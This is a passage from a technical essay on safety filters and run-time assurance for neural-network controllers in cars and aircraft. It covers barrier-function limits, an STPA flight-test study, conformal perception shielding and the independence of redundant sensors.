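If u is the car's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate dh/dt = −v − vu/8, so the filter permits only u ≤ 8(kh/v − 1). With k = 1 per second and v = 15 metres per second, the filter limits acceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 30 metres away. At 20 metres, it requires braking at 4.8 metres per second squared or more, and when the margin reaches zero, it requires the full 8.

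The proof of safety doesn't refer to the learned controller, so it holds for any command, even one that an attacker caused with an altered picture, and it stays valid after retraining. Run-time assurance therefore works without any description of the inputs on which the controller acts unsafely. Engineers instead need a conservative description of the physical states that are too close to an accident, and for the car that description takes one line and two variables.

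They also need an accurate model of how the system moves. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 15 metres per second takes 28 metres instead of 14, so the safe set above includes states from which a crash is inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail when the real system differs significantly from the model, and they discuss models that allow for a range of behaviour. The method also only works for dangers that engineers can define using measurable quantities. Nobody can write a comparable formula for how close a computer-use agent is to deleting a file that its user still needs.

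### An STPA study of a neural network with a safety filter

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a planned flight test of this design. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with one flown by a human pilot. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A separate monitor would hand control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as speed or angle of attack.

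The analysts identified the unsafe control actions without describing what might confuse the network. They gave one reason it could command something dangerous, which was that its training left out the safety constraints. They recommended using penalties during training, or training with a safety filter in place. Their explanation is far too general to predict when the network will fail, but the filter is supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

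The causes the analysts found for failures of the filter itself were much more specific. The filter might receive a false position report, take too long to compute an answer, or give a speed in feet per second to a component that uses knots. Someone might switch it off during the flight and back on when the aircraft was already too close to the other one. For the last case, the analysts required the control panel to check the separation and warn the crew. They could give such definite remedies because the filter is conventional software that engineers can read.

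The most serious dependence is that the neural network, the filter and the separate monitor all use the same position reports, so one false report can cause errors in all three. The analysts' main remedy is for the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view from the window. They wanted training to encourage the network to keep the aircraft no higher than its leader at close range, so that the pilot could see the leader. But the final goal is an aircraft without a pilot, which would need another independent source of position data. The study also assumed daylight, good visibility and no adversaries.

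### When the state comes from a camera

The car's margin h depends on the distance D, which many cars would get from a neural network that processes camera images. If an altered image makes the network miss a pedestrian, the filter receives no data about an obstacle, calculates a large margin and lets the car accelerate. The filter works as designed, but its process model is wrong. An analyst still has to describe the images for which the network gives the wrong distance, which is the original problem.

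Part of the remedy is to stop relying on a single estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a mechanism that takes a set of possible states from the perception network and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the set for the car contains distances of 18, 25 and 30 metres, the mechanism permits only actions that are safe at 18. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses examples with known answers to make the sets large enough that each contains the true state with a chosen probability. The paper demonstrates the mechanism on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

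If the chosen probability is 99% and the system makes ten estimates a second, a set will miss the true state about once every ten seconds on average. A single miss may be harmless, but several in a row may not be. The probability also holds only when new pictures come from the same source as the examples, so an attacker or a change in the weather invalidates it, just as either would invalidate a measured failure rate.

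*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* tested a similar correction on simulated cars that follow other traffic. Before the drive, a program works out which true states could have produced each estimate from the camera. During the drive, it selects from these states according to risk and passes its selection to the controller. The correction prevented the violation in 73% of 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated its safety requirements. In the other 27%, the true state sometimes fell outside the range that the program had worked out. The corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average, so the cars had not become safe merely by braking all the time.

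### Independent sensors and shared failures

A second sensor can measure the distance without the camera network. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle on one approach in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss it on one approach in a million. Engineers could support each sensor's failure rate with about 3,000 failure-free approaches, while testing the combination directly would take about 3 million.

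But these tests can't show that the failures are independent. If heavy spray blinds both sensors on one approach in 10,000, the combination fails at least 100 times as often as the calculation predicts. Confirming that such shared failures are rarer than one in a million would again take about 3 million approaches.

The choice of the second sensor matters more than the number of sensors. A second camera network may add little protection against an attack, because altered pictures that fool one network often fool another. Conventional software isn't necessarily safe either, since the hand-written stereo-matching programs misjudged striped surfaces. Radar measures reflected radio waves, so changing the camera's pixels doesn't affect it. But this protection can be lost if another trained network combines the two signals, since an attacker might find a picture that keeps the radar signal from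 affecting that network's output.

Engineers also have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer pedestrians but also brakes for either sensor's false alarms, which is dangerous with traffic close behind. If it brakes only when both agree, an attacker can prevent braking by deceiving just one. A hazard analyst can compare these rules without knowing which pictures deceive the camera, but still has to find the conditions that impair several sensors at once, such as spray, failure of a shared power supply or a common error in position. The analyst can name these conditions, but only once someone has thought of them.
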